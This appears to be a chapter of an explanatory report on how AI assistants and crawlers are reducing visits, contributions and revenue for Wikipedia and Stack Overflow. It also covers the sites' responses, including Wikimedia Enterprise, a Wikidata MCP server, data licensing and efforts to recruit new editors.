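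Researchers have measured the fall in visits, and on Stack Overflow the fall in contributions. For Wikipedia, nobody has shown how many contributors the site loses when visits fall. The closest available figures are averages from the draft 2026–27 plan of the Wikimedia Foundation (2026), the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. The Foundation estimates that Wikipedia has 1.5 billion readers a month, 7.7 million donors and 273,000 editors, or one donor for every 195 readers and one editor for every 5,500. The reader estimate counts devices, so someone with a phone and a laptop may be counted twice. The donor figure dates from 2023–24.

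The readers who stay away are not typical, so an average can mislead. The foundation says many people come for a single fact and leave, and an AI summary replaces those visits most easily. If such readers rarely edit, Wikipedia will lose a smaller share of its editors than of its visits. However, some of today's editors may have first come for a single fact, so losing those visits could still reduce the number of future editors.

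Any loss would also take years to show. Suppose a quarter of Wikipedia's 273,000 editors stop each year and about 68,000 newcomers replace them. If 8 per cent fewer readers meant 8 per cent fewer newcomers, Wikipedia would have about 5,500 fewer editors after the first year, a drop of 2 per cent that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

Use and contribution are more closely linked on Stack Overflow than on Wikipedia, because asking a question is itself a contribution. A programmer who asks ChatGPT instead adds nothing to the site for others to find.

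### Wikipedia's readers and editors

According to the Pew Research Center, the foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen roughly 8 per cent compared with the same months of 2024. The foundation counts views in its own records and uses software to separate people from bots. That spring it had noticed a surge of apparently human visits, many from Brazil, and found that they came largely from bots built to look like people. The fall in human views appeared after the foundation improved the software and reclassified the traffic.

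An article in The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, points out that bot detection always misses some bots, so Wikipedia may have fewer human readers than the charts show. It also cites Similarweb's estimate that Wikipedia's monthly visits fell by over 1.1 billion, or 23 per cent, between 2022 and 2025. The writer doubts that AI summaries are the main reason and sees a generational change in how people look for information.

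The Wikipedia study described earlier supports some of that doubt. It estimated that Google's summaries reduced search visits by only about 5 per cent, although it covered just their first eight months. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the study's measure of referrals.

Wikipedia is unusually exposed to changes at Google. The foundation says nearly 90 per cent of its visitors have historically come from Google search, while industry reports cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the share from all search engines at 70 to 80 per cent. The foundation calls the decline structural. Its target for December is to keep the fall in page views from Google below 10 per cent (Datta, 2026, *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*).

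There is much less evidence that editing has fallen. In *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024), Reeves, Yin and Simperl compared 12 language editions before and after ChatGPT's release and found no significant change in the number of editors in most of them.

In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) thought such totals might hide losses on the articles ChatGPT could best replace. They took 2,206 popular articles created since January 2020, had GPT-3.5 write an article under each title, and measured how close the two versions were in meaning. They then compared the more similar half of the articles with the less similar half, from a year before ChatGPT's release to a year after.

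Among articles no more than six months old, the similar ones lost about 29,000 views a month relative to the others. They also had about seven fewer edits a month, but that result was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

These losses are relative, since activity on the similar articles barely changed while the dissimilar ones gained edits and views. Most of the articles behind these figures were created after GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the model can't have learned from them. The similarity score may partly measure how predictable a subject is, and unpredictable subjects could have become more popular for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

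*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) later reviewed the evidence and also described the effects on editing as muted. It added that a growing share of the text in new Wikipedia articles is AI-generated. A steady number of edits could therefore hide a fall in human writing, and AI text gives experienced editors more to check.

### What crawlers cost Wikipedia

Automated traffic to Wikipedia is growing while human visits fall. Pew reports that crawlers and other bots viewed Wikipedia pages more than 88 billion times in 2025. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025), Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto of the Wikimedia Foundation report that the bandwidth used to download images, video and other media had grown 50 per cent since January 2024. They attribute the growth largely to programs collecting pictures for AI models.

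The extra load leaves less capacity for sudden surges of human interest. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia article had 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could handle. But many people also watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, filling some connections for about an hour and slowing page loads for some readers.

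Bots also cost more per page than people do. The foundation keeps copies of recently read articles in data centres around the world, and people tend to read the same popular ones. Crawlers also read obscure pages that only the core data centres hold. Mueller and colleagues found that bots made about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most expensive requests. If both figures cover the same kind of traffic, a bot's page view is about three and a half times as likely as a person's to need a core data centre.

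They found the bots by checking which visitors ran JavaScript, the code in web pages that ordinary browsers run. A bot that uses a full browser would be counted as a person, which is one reason to treat 65 per cent as a minimum.

HaeB, a Signpost writer, replied that the foundation was partly to blame. It has long offered bulk copies of Wikipedia's text, but for over a decade it had published no bulk copy of Wikimedia Commons, its collection of 144 million media files, so AI companies had no approved way to get those files in bulk. Mueller accepted that bulk copies could help some users, but said crawlers also scrape material that is already available that way. Crawler operators use the same tools on every website and have little interest in a special method for one of them. They could ignore an MCP server for the same reason.

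Limits on crawlers also affect people the foundation wants to help. Its principles include the right to fork, which lets anyone copy a whole project and run it elsewhere. HaeB thinks this right is a major reason Wikipedia has no advertisements, since volunteers could leave and take the encyclopedia with them. In April 2025, the foundation asked bots to download media at no more than 25 megabits a second. If the files average 4 megabytes, copying Commons at that speed would take nearly six years.

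### Wikimedia Enterprise

Wikipedia's licence lets companies reuse its articles, even commercially, if they give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms. The Wikimedia Foundation therefore can't sell permission to use them, as a newspaper can with its articles. Instead, a for-profit subsidiary has run a paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, since 2021. Customers get the articles in a form that programs can easily process, with rapid updates and guaranteed availability.

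Google became a customer in 2022. In January 2026, the foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity were customers too. The foundation also limits how fast certain scrapers can read its sites, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), which gives companies more reason to pay for a fast connection. Like sites that charge through Cloudflare, the foundation has bargaining power because it can refuse service, but it can refuse only speed, since anyone may get a copy of the content elsewhere.

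Datta reports that in 2026–27 the foundation wants to move more commercial bots to Enterprise and halve the time its engineers spend fighting scrapers. Enterprise income can pay for servers and replace some lost donations, but it doesn't replace editors. An AI company that pays for every article it uses may still send Wikipedia no readers. If a few AI companies supplied much of the budget, they might also gain influence that millions of small donors don't have.

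### Wikidata through MCP

Wikidata is a sister project of Wikipedia that stores facts as separate statements, such as a city's population or a writer's date of birth. In October 2025, Wikimedia Deutschland, the Wikimedia movement's German association, launched the Wikidata Embedding Project with Jina.AI and DataStax. Programs had previously searched Wikidata by keyword or with a specialised query language. The project lets them search by meaning, using embeddings, as NLWeb does, so a search for tram accidents could find an entry about a streetcar derailment.

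The project also works with MCP, so an assistant can search the entries, read their statements and use them in an answer. Access is free, so an assistant built by a student can use the same facts as one built by Google.

A free server benefits a site that wants people to reuse its content. The assistant gets current facts instead of relying on its model's training. One precise query can also replace crawling many pages, if the assistant's maker chooses the server over its crawlers.

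Wikidata loses few visits to the server, since programs have always been among its main users. Even Wikipedia might lose fewer visits to a similar server than one would expect. The break-even price calculated earlier depended most on the share of readers who would come to the site if it blocked the assistant. For Wikipedia, that share is probably close to zero, because anyone may copy the encyclopedia and the assistant can use one of the copies.

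But the server does nothing to repair the loop. The result of a tool call doesn't include a Wikipedia page's edit button or any appeal for donations. MCP doesn't require credit, and neither does Wikidata's licence, which waives all rights in the data. Someone who gets an answer from Wikidata may never learn that volunteers maintain it.

A site could try to recruit contributors through its MCP server. The server could return an error-reporting link with each fact, or a note that an entry lacks a date the user might know. With MCP Apps, it could even show an edit form inside the chat. Volunteers would then have to deal with corrections, some written by the assistant, from people who had never seen the site's rules. The assistant's maker would also decide whether users saw the invitation.

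### How much ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow

In the best-known study of Stack Overflow, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated what would have happened without ChatGPT by comparing the site with four others that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. They chose a Russian version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese equivalent, Segmentfault, because ChatGPT was not officially available in Russia or China. They also chose two sites about university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT was then poor at.

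Their model covers January 2022 to May 2023. In simplified form, it is:

log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × (Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release)

The site effect accounts for differences in size between the sites, and the week effect accounts for holidays and other events that affect all five. The coefficient β measures the change on Stack Overflow alone, and its estimated value is −0.163. Since e^−0.163 is about 0.85, Stack Overflow had about 15 per cent fewer posts than expected over the six months. The gap widened as more people adopted ChatGPT, and reached about 25 per cent by the end of April.

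They consider 25 per cent a minimum, because some Russian and Chinese programmers used ChatGPT anyway and activity on the comparison sites may have fallen too. The figure covers both questions and answers. For questions alone, the average fall was 10 per cent, a less certain estimate. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen used a different method and found that posts fell by about 20 per cent within 15 weeks.

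No comparison of this kind is possible for later years, because capable models have since become available in Russia and China and have improved at mathematics. What remains is the raw count of questions, which Cornelißen (2026) gives in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
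| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The count leaves out deleted questions. Moderators and users have had longer to delete old ones, so the true fall is probably even steeper.

### Other causes of the decline

Questions had already fallen 47 per cent from their peak when ChatGPT was released. Many users blame hostile moderators, Techzine reports, and the site's policy of keeping only a limited number of high-quality questions makes it hard to attract newcomers. The size of the archive may also have contributed to the decline. It holds roughly 24 million questions, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*, so a programmer with a common problem can often find an old answer.

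These causes work slowly, so they fit the long decline better than the sudden drop after November 2022. The weekly number of posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year, then fell by 20,000 in six months. Unfriendly moderation may still have made the later collapse worse, since people leave a forum more readily when they have been treated badly there and can get patient answers elsewhere.

### Did AI replace only routine questions?

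Early evidence suggested that ChatGPT had taken over more than the simple and repetitive questions, which the public could have lost with little harm. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in how users voted on posts. Moderately experienced users cut their posting by more than 20 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for first-time users. Experts reduced their answers in particular, perhaps because fewer people were there to see them. Burtch and colleagues, however, found a sharp fall among new users, and the disagreement between the two studies remains unexplained.

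Over a longer period, easy questions did disappear fastest. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, checked against human judgments, to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about 33 per cent before ChatGPT to under 7 per cent three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 per cent.

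AI may have replaced routine questions first, but most of the advanced ones have gone too, even though they now make up a larger share of the total. If those shares held for the whole site, programmers asked about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,200 in December 2025, a fall of 86 per cent. By September 2026, the monthly total for questions of any kind was below 1,000.

The disappearance of easy questions also matters because, as Han and colleagues point out, beginners have traditionally started with simple problems. Someone who never asks or answers an easy question may never become the expert who answers the hard ones.

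Stack Overflow's head of community replied in October 2026 that predictions of its death "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge", Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reports. This is fair of the archive, and PPC Land notes that the number of questions doesn't show how many people read the site. But the archive can't cover future software, and old answers go out of date.

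It is still unclear whether the last step of the loop harms the models. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warned that models would run short of human writing to learn from. Models have kept getting better at programming as the questions dwindled, so any shortage has not yet visibly held them back. They can also learn from documentation, code and their own users' conversations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also warned about competition, and these conversations support that concern. Anyone, including a new AI company, could learn from the problems programmers solved on Stack Overflow, but only OpenAI can learn from those they solve in ChatGPT.

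### Licences and a server for companies

Stack Overflow has responded by selling its existing content to AI developers. It made agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024 and now offers developers "decades of verified, technical knowledge" through Stack Data Licensing, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Because volunteers wrote that knowledge under an open licence, the company is mainly selling convenient and orderly access, much as Wikimedia Enterprise does.

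Dash, a former member of the company's board, says AI companies trained models on the members' generosity without giving anything back. A licence pays the company but not the people who wrote the answers, and some volunteers may be less willing to write for free what somebody else will sell.

Stack Overflow's other main product, Stack Internal, is a private question-and-answer site for a single firm's employees. The company relaunched it under that name in November 2025 with an MCP server, which lets a customer's AI assistants search what its employees have written. For example, an engineer could ask her coding assistant why the payment system rejects certain cards and get an explanation that a colleague wrote two years ago.

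Like Der Spiegel's server, this one offers material that an AI company can't get by crawling. People write on the firm's internal site as part of their jobs, so it doesn't depend on volunteers. The public loses little directly, because a firm would never have published most of these questions. But the server brings no one back to the public site, and when an engineer writes a general solution on the internal site, it stays inside the firm.

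### Finding new contributors

Neither site can protect itself by closing its pages. Their licences let people keep using existing copies, and a login would keep out new volunteers along with the bots. Both can sell a better service to heavy users. Recruiting contributors is harder than selling that service, and Wikipedia has more ways to try than Stack Overflow does.

One is credit, and the foundation has published a framework for how other companies should attribute Wikipedia's content. Datta reports that the foundation plans to measure how many visitors come from sites that use the framework, and that it wants at least four companies to feature Wikipedia's content prominently and with proper credit. If AI assistants used the framework, the measurements would show whether visible credit leads to visits. The low click rates from AI answers suggest it would lead to few, though credit also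 reminds people that Wikipedia exists, even if they don't click.

The foundation is also trying to get more from the readers it still has. It wants four million people to install its app, because app users read far more pages a month than mobile website users. It is breaking editing into small, guided tasks that people can do on a phone. If one reader in 5,000 edited instead of one in 5,500, the number of editors would stay about the same despite a 9 per cent fall in readers. The foundation also hopes to raise the number of new recurring donors by at least 8 per cent.

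Such methods would help Stack Overflow less, because its volunteers need questions to answer, and a programmer whose assistant has fixed her code has no reason to post one. A Wikipedia reader can still correct a mistake she notices in an article, even if an assistant has already answered her question.
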